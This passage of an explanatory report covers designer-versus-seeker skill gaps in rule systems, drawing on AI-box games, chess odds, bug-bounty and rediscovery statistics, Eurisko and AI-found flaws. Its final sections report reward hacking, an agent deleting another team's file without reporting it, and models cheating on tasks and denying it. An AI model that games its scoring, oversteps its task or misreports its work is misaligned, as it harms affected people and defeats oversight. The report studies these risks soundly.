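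Yudkowsky's five games are weak evidence that gatekeepers resist better when more money is at stake. He won three, including both low-stakes games, but if the stakes had made no difference and his three wins had fallen at random, they would have included both of those games 30% of the time. The gatekeepers also differed in outlook, since Yudkowsky thought those in the high-stakes games were merely curious, whereas the first two had seemed certain that nothing could persuade them.

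Nobody has published the text of Yudkowsky's games. He made secrecy a condition so that people couldn't read the argument and say they would have answered it better. That worry is reasonable, but secrecy also prevents anyone from checking why a gatekeeper gave in. A gatekeeper might have wanted to publicise the dangers of AI, or just got tired. One of Tuxedage's opponents read the log of another game and confirmed that the players had kept to the rules. A reader of Datawitch's account suggested making such checks routine, with a trusted third party answering a few set questions about each game.

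The record is also selective. Another reader had won as the gatekeeper but never reported it, presumably because refusing for two hours leaves little to write about. Results depend, too, on what counts as a win. In the game described in *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, the gatekeeper formally won because the AI stayed in its box, even though the AI obtained the medical databases of 500 hospitals and released tiny robots into the atmosphere.

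Above all, role-play doesn't create a capability gap. A person pretending to be superintelligent may prepare more and want more to win, but still has human abilities. The gatekeepers also knew that nothing dangerous would get out. If the reports are honest, some people who felt certain they would refuse gave in to another human within a few hours. A more persuasive AI could presumably do the same, but the win counts don't show how often it would succeed or how large a gap it would need.

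### Chess programs that give up a piece

Chess programs are harmless superhuman seekers that can be handicapped to measure a large capability gap. A top program would win nearly every normal game against a human, so its results would hit the same ceiling as the puzzle scores at picoCTF. If the program starts without one of its pieces, which chess players call "giving odds", the human has a chance and the results can show how large the gap is.

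The program Leela Chess Zero has versions specially trained for such games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports on an event last November in which 17 people, with official ratings from 1900 to 2463, were given an extra rook and plenty of time against the program. They played for prize money at a club, which ruled out secret computer help. The table also includes faster "blitz" games against much stronger players. These come from the same report, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the project.

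| The program gives up | Time per player | Human opponents | Program's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players, average rating 2166 | 71% of 31 games |
| Rook | The same | The nine of them with chess titles | 68% of 17 games |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average 2714 | 75% of 59 games |
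| Rook | The same | Hikaru Nakamura, a leading grandmaster | 68% of 14 games |
| Knight | Blitz | Nakamura | 88% of 16 games |
| Queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Felix Xie, an international master | 56% of 57 games |
| Queen, in return for a knight | The same | Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 at blitz | 41% of 34 games |

Xiong was the only player to beat the queen-for-knight version overall, in a challenge with a $300 prize. Several other grandmasters tried and failed.

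These scores show how much skill it takes to offset a constraint. In the long games, the program scored 71% against opponents with an average rating of 2166. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a 155-point rating advantage, so the program performed like a player rated 2321 despite the missing rook. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a fair match at this speed would need an opponent rated about 2400 if the program gives up a rook, or about 2600 if it gives up a knight. A player with the international master title, one below grandmaster, would therefore be an even match for the program at rook odds.

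The figures are less exact than they look. The program's performance rose with the strength of its opponents, partly because it readily accepts draws when it is in a bad position, and weaker players were happy to take them. In addition, many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers who were probably better than their ratings.

A rook is normally a decisive advantage between strong players, so a human who starts a rook ahead should win with good enough play. In Jerusalem, nobody won with an accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost with scores of 90–92%. The program kept the position complicated until its opponent made a mistake. A rule system could fail in the same way if its design is sound on paper but its designer has to apply it for hours without error.

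Handicaps also become less effective as the stronger side improves. In one month of 2024, Sadler recorded 57 points out of 61 for the program in moderately fast games at knight odds, a result he found astounding. By late 2025, it was beating some of the world's best players at blitz without a rook. Someone who limits an AI system's permissions so that people can keep up with it would have to keep checking whether the limit is still enough. They would also need to know that the limit holds, because an AI system, unlike a chess program missing a rook, may find a way to undo its handicap by getting more permissions.

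### Adding time, people or tools

Extra time can offset a large gap. The program played at blitz speed even in the long Jerusalem games, so almost all the extra time went to the humans. By comparing these games with the blitz games against top grandmasters, Leela Chess Zero estimated that the slower clock was worth about 600 rating points to the humans. That is three times the difference between a knight handicap and a rook handicap. Different people played in the two formats, so the estimate depends on their ratings being comparable.

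Access to a better player is easier to adjust in small steps. In *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess*, Keren (2026) matched two equally strong copies of a chess program and let one take a few moves from a much stronger helper. Without help, that copy's average score was 0.51, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

| Moves taken from the helper | Average score | Equivalent rating lead |
|---|---|---|
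| 1 | 0.67 | About 120 points |
| 2 | 0.77 | About 210 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | About 300 points |
| 4 | 0.91 | About 400 points |

The timing of the help mattered more than the number of moves. When the helper stepped in at random moments, even five moves raised the score only to 0.585. The helper had to follow the whole game and predict the weaker program's next move to choose the moment well, so even one move of help required a lot of expert analysis. Keren hopes to test people, but so far both players have been programs.

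An experimenter could also create a gap by adding more people to the side seeking loopholes, though nobody can yet say how many ordinary seekers equal one expert. Larger teams found more flaws in Build It, Break It, Fix It, but the teams chose their own size, just as NeuroGrid's entrants chose whether to use AI. An experimenter could instead assign team size and AI use at random.

### A study with measured skill on both sides

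None of these experiments varies the skill of the designer and the seeker separately in a contest over rules. A study could do so by sorting designers and seekers into three skill levels each, then matching every level of designer with every level of seeker. This would give nine groups of pairings, with one seeker attacking one designer's rules in each pairing.

The task could be to write expense rules for an imaginary company. Each designer writes the rules and gives the researchers a sealed list of outcomes the rules are meant to prevent, such as the company paying for a family holiday. The seeker then has two hours to find a claim that complies with the rules but produces one of those outcomes. Three referees, who don't know who wrote the rules or the claim, decide whether the claim succeeds. Because the list is sealed, designers can't say afterwards that they never minded a particular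 result, or always meant to forbid it.

The researchers would measure everybody's skill before the main contest, using different tasks. Seekers might attack a set of old rule systems with known loopholes, and designers might write lending rules for a library, which a fixed panel would then attack. If the researchers sorted seekers by their success in the main contest, skilled seekers would break more rule systems by definition. The preliminary tests need to be fairly long to reduce the role of luck. People who reach the top level partly by luck will do worse in the main contest, which makes the difference between levels look smaller than it is.

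The loophole seekers should differ only in skill, with the same information, time allowed and payment for each loophole. But researchers can't assign skill at random, and skilled people may also be more motivated. Recording how long each seeker actually works would show some of that difference.

### How many pairings it needs

Suppose that one group of seekers breaks 40% of the rule systems it attacks and another breaks 60%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. These correspond to the constants 0.84 and 1.96 in the formula for the number of independent pairings in each group:

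n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

So each group needs about 95 pairings, if no designer appears twice. Writing good rules takes longer than attacking them, so it would be cheaper to have several seekers attack each designer's rules. But those attacks aren't independent, because a badly written set of rules will fall to most of its attackers. If each designer meets m seekers, the required number of pairings grows by a factor of

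1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ, the intra-cluster correlation, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between designers in the same group. With ρ at 0.1, ten seekers per designer give a factor of 1.9 and about 180 pairings.

| Seekers per designer | Factor | Pairings per group | Designers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | About 95 | 95 |
| 5 | 1.4 | About 130 | 27 |
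| 10 | 1.9 | About 180 | 18 |
| 20 | 2.9 | About 275 | 14 |

The researchers need at least about ten designers per group, however many seekers they recruit, because each extra attack on the same rules adds less information. The value of 0.1 for ρ is a guess. If ρ were 0.3, ten seekers per designer would require about 350 pairings, so a small pilot study to estimate ρ would be worthwhile.

Even slight dependence between sessions could matter in the debate experiment. Michael and colleagues calculated a p-value of 0.04 for the difference between debate and consultancy by treating sessions as independent, though they acknowledged that the sessions weren't fully independent because stories and participants recurred. They ran further checks, but if dependence had increased the variance of the estimated difference by a factor of only 1.1, the p-value would have risen to 0.05.

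The full study would need 54 designers, 18 at each level, and could use 180 seekers, 60 at each level. If every seeker attacked three rule systems from each level of designer, each of the nine groups would have 180 pairings. At two hours each, the 1,620 pairings would take 3,240 hours, or 18 hours per seeker. Attacks by the same seeker would also be somewhat correlated. This correlation mostly cancels when the two groups being compared share the same seekers, but comparing groups with different designers and different seekers would need about 200 pairings per group instead of 180.

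Break rates also need to stay near the middle of the range. Distinguishing 96% from 98% would take more than 1,100 independent pairings in each group. If experts broke nearly everything, the researchers could give the experts less time, as chess players do with stronger opponents, and measure how large a cut brings their break rate down to 50%.

### What it could find out

With nine groups of known ability, researchers could estimate the task's tilt and the two slopes in the equation based on the work of Engels and colleagues. They couldn't do this with a single contest. The nine groups' break rates are enough to estimate these three numbers and leave six results to check whether the equation fits.

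The study could also test whether the size of the gap is enough to predict how often seekers win. The gap between a beginner designer and an intermediate seeker might be the same as the gap between an intermediate designer and an expert seeker. If seekers break 60% of the rule systems in both cases, the size of the gap may be enough. If they break 50% in the first case and 70% in the second, the seeker's advantage grows as both sides improve, and a test among beginners would make experts' rules look safer than they are. Existing contests don't allow this comparison because they record, at best, participants' years of experience, which predicted little in Build It, Break It, Fix It.

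Testing whether better designers reduce the advantage of better seekers takes more data, because it means comparing two differences rather than two break rates. Detecting a 20-point change in the effect of seeker skill would need about twice as many pairings in each group.

Finally, the researchers could give a randomly chosen half of the seekers four hours instead of two. If intermediate seekers with four hours broke as many rule systems as experts with two, the extra two hours would roughly make up for the difference in skill on this task. If they still broke far fewer, a designer couldn't prepare for an expert just by giving ordinary testers more time.

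## How many loopholes remain when a human search ends?

When people stop testing a set of rules, its designers have a list of the loopholes the testers found. They still need to know how many the testers missed.

If two groups searched separately and found mostly the same loopholes, there may be few left, but there are probably many more if their lists hardly overlap. Biologists use this idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch has marks.

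### Estimating what both teams missed

Suppose team A finds 40 flaws in a program and team B finds 30, with 20 flaws on both lists. Team B found half of team A's flaws. If it was just as good at finding the flaws that team A missed, its 30 are half of all the flaws in the program, so there are 60:

total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

| | Team B found it | Team B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Team A found it | 20 | 20 |
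| Team A missed it | 10 | 10 (estimated) |

The teams found 50 different flaws between them, so about 10 remain.

Small changes in the overlap change the estimate a lot. If the teams had 15 flaws in common, the estimated total would be 80, with 25 still to find. If they had 25 in common, the total would be 48, with three still to find. The designer therefore has to recognise when two reports describe the same flaw, which the organisers of Build It, Break It, Fix It often couldn't do. The teams also have to work independently, since sharing tips increases the overlap and makes the program look safer than it is.

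### Flaws that neither team could find

If there are also 100 flaws that neither team has the skill to find, team A still finds 40 flaws, team B still finds 30, and they still have 20 in common. The estimate is still 60, so the designer still expects 10 more flaws, but 110 remain. The estimate would be the same for any number of such flaws, because capture-recapture estimates only how many flaws the searchers are able to find.

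Real flaws range from easy to hard to find, rather than being either possible or impossible, and this causes a similar error. Suppose two teams search a program that has 40 easy flaws, which each team has an 80% chance of finding, and 60 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each team finds 38 flaws and about 26 of these are the same, so the estimated total is 55. The teams have found about 50 between them and would conclude that about five remain, but about 50 do, nearly all of them hard.

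The easy flaws cause this error because they appear on both lists and make the overlap large. For two teams with the same chance p of finding any given flaw, the estimate is roughly

estimated total = true total × (average of p)² / (average of p²)

The average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so uneven difficulty always lowers this estimate. Here the fraction is 0.38² / 0.262, or 0.55.

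The estimate can also be too high if the teams have different specialities. If one team looks only for memory errors and the other only for faulty permissions, their lists will not overlap, however few flaws there are. Real teams also differ, though less completely. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 31,000 security reports on two web browsers, Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome. The makers' own staff and outside researchers reported significantly different types of flaw. Comparing their lists could therefore give too high an estimate of the remaining flaws, though it would still leave out flaws that neither group could find.

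### Anderson's attacker and defender

Even if every flaw were equally easy to find, a huge search could miss the one that an attacker uses. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson made this argument in his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, using an imaginary contest. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer. Brian, who works for the British Army, has to find the flaws first. The software has 1,000,000 bugs, and each turns up on average once in 1,000,000,000 hours of testing. Paddy has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of experts and the help of allied governments, which give him 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

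With a million bugs, one turns up about every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds about one a year. Brian finds

10,000,000 / 1,000 = 10,000

That is 1% of the bugs, so the chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug is about 1%. Anderson's text gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would be right if Brian had 100 million hours. This error makes Brian look ten times as effective as he is, so correcting it strengthens the argument.

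Anderson also writes that Brian will have found Paddy's bug after ten years. If a bug turns up on average once in M hours, the chance of finding it in T hours of random testing is

1 − e^(−T/M)

After ten years, Brian has done 100 million hours of testing, and his chance is 1 − e^(−0.1), or just under 10%. He would need about 69 years for an even chance, and Paddy would have found dozens of other bugs by then.

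Anderson considers three things that could help the defender. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security. Paddy would then need about 100 helpers to find one of these a year, but Brian would still find only 1% of them. Second, a single repair might remove many flaws at once, as a better compiler (the software that turns code into a working program) can do for some memory errors. Third, the defender could make the security-critical part of the system small enough to check thoroughly. Suppose this part has a thousandth of the bugs, and Brian encounters each one a thousand times as often because he tests nothing else. His chance of missing any particular bug in a year would be e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

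The argument is weaker when some bugs are much easier to find than others. Paddy would then probably find an easy one, which Brian would probably have found already. With Anderson's numbers, two modest searches of the same software would almost never find the same bug. Researchers have since measured how often separate searches find the same bug.

### How often people find the same flaw

The rediscovery rate is the share of known flaws that somebody else finds independently. For team A's flaws in the first example, it was 20 out of 40, or 50%. Governments care about this rate because an intelligence agency that keeps a flaw secret to spy on others leaves its own country's citizens exposed to anyone else who finds it.

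In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the RAND Corporation studied a stock of just over 200 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. A private group had collected them over 14 years, mostly by finding the flaws itself. Ablon and Bogart counted how many of the flaws other people discovered and made public. The share was 5.76% of the stock in a typical year, 0.87% in a typical 90-day period, and about 40% over the whole 14 years.

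Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher rates of rediscovery. They examined reports of serious flaws in four pieces of software and counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two parties had reported it.

| Software | Serious flaws | Rediscovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (web browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone operating system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
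| Firefox (web browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption software) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The difference is even greater over short periods. Within three months of the first report, other people had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android ones, both more than ten times RAND's 90-day figure.

Much of the difference probably comes from the kinds of flaw each study covered. RAND's private group kept flaws that it could turn into working exploits. Herr and colleagues included any flaw that the software's makers rated as serious, whether or not anyone could easily use it. Some of these were probably quite easy to find.

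The studies also compared different groups. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers and public researchers look for different flaws with different methods, and that automatic testing often finds different flaws from the ones people find by studying the code. In the other study, the two parties could be any two people or organisations, including Google's automatic testing system, and they may often have used similar tools.

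Both methods miss some rediscoveries. Herr and colleagues could count them only until the maker released a fix, since hardly anyone reports a flaw that is already public. Ablon and Bogart counted only flaws that became public, so their figures would miss one that a foreign spy agency found and quietly used. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* similarly argues that how often secret flaws become public isn't quite what most worries critics of government secrecy.

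Part of the gap may also come from how RAND calculated its annual rate. Ablon and Bogart estimated separately that an exploit survives for an average of 6.9 years before somebody else makes its flaw public. They assumed a constant risk, and on that assumption the share that becomes public within a year is

1 − e^(−1/6.9) ≈ 13%

That is more than double their 5.76%, and close to the overall rate in the other study. The 6.9-year estimate excludes exploits whose status was unknown and those that stopped working because of unrelated software changes, while the 5.76% is a median of yearly rates for a stock that included both. The two studies' results may therefore be closer over a full year than their headline figures are, although the gap at 90 days remains large.

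Poor records add uncertainty. Two parties independently found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, after it had been in the code for years. OpenSSL's records credit only one of them, so the 3.5% rate leaves out the best-known rediscovery. Chrome's records led to overcounting. Herr and Schneier (2017) explain in *What You See Is What You Get* that they had to correct the first version of their paper because many supposed rediscoveries were automatic duplicates from Google's testing system or repeat reports by the same person.

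A low rediscovery rate is also hard to interpret. Ablon and Bogart point out that it could mean that flaws are plentiful, so people seldom find the same one, or that each flaw is very hard to find. Repairing one flaw may help a lot if flaws are few but hard to find, but it does little if they are plentiful, because an attacker can find another.

The timing of rediscoveries suggests that some flaws are much easier to find than others. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of the rediscoveries they counted in both Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Atefi and colleagues likewise found that the chance of rediscovery fell quickly in the first few days and then declined slowly. They infer that a limited number of flaws are easy to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time. Some early rediscoveries may have another cause, such as several people examining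 new code at once. But if the inference is right, capture-recapture will tend to underestimate the number of flaws left in software like this.

### Why bounty hunters stop finding flaws

Many organisations run "bug bounty" programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 of these programmes hosted on the website HackerOne.

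Each hunter's success in a given programme falls steeply. The researchers estimated that the frequency of a hunter's k-th find is proportional to k^(−1.85), so for every 100 hunters who make a first find, about 28 make a second and only one or two make a tenth. Later finds tend to pay more, but not enough to make up for the falling chance of success.

The rate of finds across a whole programme declines more slowly, roughly in proportion to t^(−0.4), where t is the time since launch. The tenth week brings about 40% as many finds as the first, and the last week of the first year brings about 20% as many. Programmes differ, and Twitter's rate was almost constant.

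New hunters partly explain why the total holds up better than any individual's success. A programme's finds were proportional to its number of hunters raised to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many finds. Maillart and colleagues argue that newcomers each bring a different mix of skills and habits, so they notice flaws that others have overlooked. They recommend that programmes put more effort into recruiting new hunters than into keeping those who have already done well.

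The evidence for this is only a correlation, and programmes with more flaws to find probably attract more hunters. In a system with a limited number of flaws, finds also can't keep growing faster than the number of hunters. But the steep decline in individual hunters' finds does suggest that one hunter's failure to find more flaws is a poor guide to how many remain.

Hunters may also stop because a better opportunity appears elsewhere. In the researchers' simplest model, each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month at each existing one. The older software presumably hadn't become safer, but its easy flaws were gone and the new programme offered fresh ones. Reports can therefore drop because hunters have less reason to search, even if flaws remain.

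This also makes it risky to extrapolate from a falling discovery rate. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment estimated how quickly people were using up the supply of flaws in the operating system OpenBSD. A larger dataset showed that the decline began later and was slower than the first analysis had predicted.

### What a failed search is worth

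How much a failed search should reassure a system's designer depends on how likely the search was to find a flaw if one existed. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 50% chance that the system has a serious flaw. If the search had a 90% chance of finding such a flaw and found nothing, the chance that one exists falls to about 9%. If the search had only a 10% chance of finding it, the chance falls only to about 47%.

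The designer needs to know who looked for loopholes, how long they spent and whether they would have reported what they found. If thousands of paid experts have searched for years, any flaw they missed is probably hard to find. But a system that has merely been available for years may have had almost no serious testing, like a video game with only one speedrunner.

Searchers may also have looked in the wrong places. Atefi and colleagues identified 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had used. Outside researchers reported relatively few flaws in the part of the browser that these 18 most often affected. Eighteen flaws are too few to establish a pattern, but they illustrate how a busy bounty programme can overlook the kinds of flaws attackers use.

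A lack of reported loopholes is weaker evidence that none remain when those who find them have a reason to keep quiet. Ablon and Bogart estimate that about a quarter of exploits last more than nine and a half years before anyone else makes the flaw public. Throughout that time, outsiders could be unaware of the flaw while at least one group had a program that exploited it. Anderson adds that an intelligence agency gets credit for successful spying, while its leaders may never learn how many foreign attacks it could have prevented by reporting the flaw.

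A designer can partly measure how thorough a search is by planting flaws and counting how many the testers find, much as the Twente researchers planted cheats in their exam. If the testers find 18 of 20 planted flaws, they would probably find most others of the same kind. But designers can only plant flaws they have thought of, so the test gives little evidence about flaws that nobody involved can imagine.

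More time doesn't solve this problem. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has no serious flaw, a 25% chance that it has one the testers could find, and a 25% chance that it has one beyond their ability. If they search for so long that they would certainly have found any flaw within their reach, and they find nothing, the chance that a flaw exists is

0.25 / (0.50 + 0.25) ≈ 33%

If the same people searched for another decade with the same skills and tools, it would still be 33%. To reduce it further, the designer has to either simplify the system until somebody can check all of it or bring in seekers who can find what the first group couldn't. AI systems have already done this in software that people had examined for years.

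## What has happened where the seeker was an AI system?

As early as 1981, AI systems were finding loopholes that people had missed. That July, players of the science-fiction game *Traveller* met in San Mateo, California, for a tournament in which each spent an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of warships and then fought the others. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, won with a fleet he had developed using a program called Eurisko, although he had never played the game or seen anyone play it.

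### Eurisko's fleets

The rules were more than 100 pages long. A player could include up to 100 ships and had to choose about 50 features for each, such as its armour, fuel and weapons. Eurisko started with a conventional fleet of 20 large ships, changed it at random and simulated battles between the versions. *Nature of Heuristics III* (Lenat, 1983) explains that the program then compared the winner with the loser and turned the differences into rules of thumb, which guided its later changes. It ran some 10,000 battles before the tournament, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984).

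Eurisko's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with small missiles. Nearly everyone else brought about 20 big ships. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and sank only five, but it had enough ships left to keep fighting. After five exchanges, the opponent had no ships left.

Some of the fleet's advantages came purely from loopholes. A hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 82 people became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Another loophole turned up by accident, when a lifeboat kept surviving in a simulated battle because nothing could hit it. Damaged ships could withdraw for repairs, so a fleet with one unhittable ship could hold off the enemy until the rest had recovered. In the final, Lenat's opponent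 surrendered once Lenat explained this.

The organisers banned repairs for 1982 and made other changes that ruled out most of Eurisko's best designs. Lenat and Eurisko won again, this time mainly with fast ships that had no armour. One rule of thumb from the first year, that the best choice was usually close to an extreme but not quite at it, still worked. Johnson reports that the organisers threatened to end the tournament if Eurisko won a third time, so Lenat stopped entering.

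It's unclear how much of this the program did. Lenat looked through the results every morning, deleted bad rules of thumb and rewarded good ones. He gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. A sceptic in *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* thinks even 40% is probably too high, because Lenat was promoting his software. Neither estimate is based on a test, such as entering a second fleet that Lenat had designed by himself.

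The human players were also closer behind the AI system than the story usually suggests. The runner-up in 1981 had a similar but less extreme fleet. In *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft of possible rule changes, Housman (1982) calls the nuclear missile the best weapon of the first season and complains that many players were using robot pilots to get around a limit on pilots. The game's designers, though, had concluded from their own computer model that the best possible fleet was about 20 giant ships. They had computing power, but presumably used it to refine the kind of fleet they already expected.

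Lenat told Johnson that the final rules for 1982 came out only a week or so before the event, which makes the second win look like very fast adaptation. But a copy of Housman's February 1982 draft, which already proposed abolishing repairs, survives among Stanford's old computer files in a directory marked with Lenat's initials. Lenat may have had five months to prepare for the most important change.

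### Regulations with the repairs removed

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, published in June 2026, describes the SocioHack experiments, in which a language model looked for loopholes in regulations rather than in games. The experiments used 72 rule systems, divided into three sets. The table shows the share of known loopholes the model found in each set, with and without special training.

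| Test set | Rule systems | Source of the loopholes | Found after training | Found without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 32 | Real rules, with later repairs removed | 61.25% | 53.75% |
| Synthetic | 20 | Invented rules with planted loopholes | 51.95% | 44.15% |
| Fictional | 20 | The synthetic rules, moved to imaginary worlds | 52.10% | 60.60% |

In training, the model read the rules and a list of what earned or lost points, then wrote six plans in each of ten rounds. A second model simulated the results, and training made the first model more likely to write plans like the high-scoring ones. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule to close it. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes. On the historical set, its precision was 90.85%, meaning that this share of its plans matched a loophole somebody had really closed. The 61.25% figure is its recall.

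The model may simply have read about these cases, since the researchers collected them from news reports, forums and policy documents, the kind of text that language models learn from. In the airline ticket case, the winning plan combined several well-known tricks, such as booking a cheaper flight that continues beyond the traveller's real destination and getting off early. That plan matched nine of the ten known repairs, so a broad summary of familiar advice can earn a very high score.

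The case of American drug patents has the same problem. The model first found the loophole that Congress closed in 2003, then one that the Supreme Court restricted in 2013, and then some that Congress has only considered closing. The paper presents this as evidence that the model went beyond the historical record. But people had already publicly debated those later reforms, so the model could have been reproducing ideas from that debate.

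The fictional set was meant to rule this out. It keeps the logic of each synthetic loophole but moves it to a setting such as a magical academy, where the names offer no clues. Without training, the model still found 60.6% of the loopholes there, so it didn't need to have read about a particular case. It may have recognised a familiar type, since the planted loopholes follow ten patterns from earlier research. Experienced speedrunners similarly try old kinds of glitch on a new game.

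Training raised recall by 7.5 percentage points on the historical set but lowered it by 8.5 on the fictional one, so most of the success came from what the model could already do with 60 tries. Training may still teach something general. At its best, a model trained only on the historical rules found over 15 percentage points more of the loopholes in each invented set than models trained on that set. However, that comparison uses the most successful stage of training, which makes the result look stronger than it is.

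The AI model that matched plans to known loopholes agreed with the human verdict on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. Two people working separately agreed with each other on only 83, so whether a plan matches a known loophole is partly a matter of opinion.

The model was fairly small, and four others found 46–52% of the historical loopholes. None of them needed to be better at law than the regulators. They had many tries, immediate feedback and no other work to do, much like Harvey's lottery group.

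Repairing the rules didn't stop the model from finding loopholes either. The researchers extended training to 100 rounds for five of the historical cases. In the drug patent case, the rules were repaired 58 times while the model found 64 loopholes. Scores peaked early in most cases, but later plans often reused the same trick, reworded to comply with the latest repair. Speedrunners have the same difficulty when they ban glitches one at a time.

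### Flaws in software and cryptography

SocioHack's researchers knew the answers in advance, but in ordinary software, AI systems have been finding flaws that nobody had reported. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

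Human searches had evidently missed a great many flaws. Human experts might have found many of them in the same number of hours, though at far greater expense, so the count doesn't show that people couldn't have found them. But the designer faces the same problem whether the new seekers are more skilled or only cheaper.

VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. If the total number of flaws has doubled, the number exploited has roughly doubled too.

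Repairs haven't kept up with the flaws AI finds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws its AI had found, and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. That is a repair rate of about 4%, although the list may be missing some fixes. A rich company can do much better. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year.

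Cryptography is a harder test, because mathematicians have searched the main algorithms for decades and can build a reputation by breaking one. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a *Joint statement* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, 2026). This is some of the best evidence so far that AI can find something that experts have missed despite a long search and strong incentives.

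It is much less clear how serious the weaknesses are. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say that there is no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. The Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. In cryptography, a "weakness" can mean anything from a practical attack to one that still needs an impractical amount of computing. The companies did take the findings seriously enough to reschedule their own switch to the newer standards for the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

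The statement also doesn't make clear whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, a third developer with a similar model could probably find those weaknesses too, and secrecy would protect the algorithms only briefly.

### Ability and willingness to cheat

Eurisko also found a loophole in its own scoring. Lenat noticed that the value of one new rule of thumb kept rising, although the rule did nothing useful. According to Johnson, the rule looked for the most valuable new ideas and entered its own name as their creator. AI researchers now call this kind of behavior reward hacking and have started to measure how often models do it.

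The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* this month. It gives AI agents ordinary tasks and records the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The table combines the tracker's rates with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

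| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These figures measure how often a model cheats, not how well it could. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, but it also beat the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, so a lack of skill doesn't explain its low rate. A designer therefore needs to measure both frequency and skill, because a very capable model that seldom looks for loopholes could still find a serious one when it does.

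A low average can also hide a serious problem in a single scenario. A model that cheated in 20% of its runs of one scenario, and never in the other 24, would average 0.8%.

Undetected cheating lowers the measured rate here too, as it does in exam records. In July, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on hacking tasks without prompting any of them to cheat. It counted an action as cheating if the rules prohibited it or it went outside the agreed scope of the task. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI used another AI model to search the records and treats its counts as minimums, because that model may have missed some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds AISI's warning that more capable models could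 cheat in more harmful and harder-to-detect ways, even if they cheated no more often.

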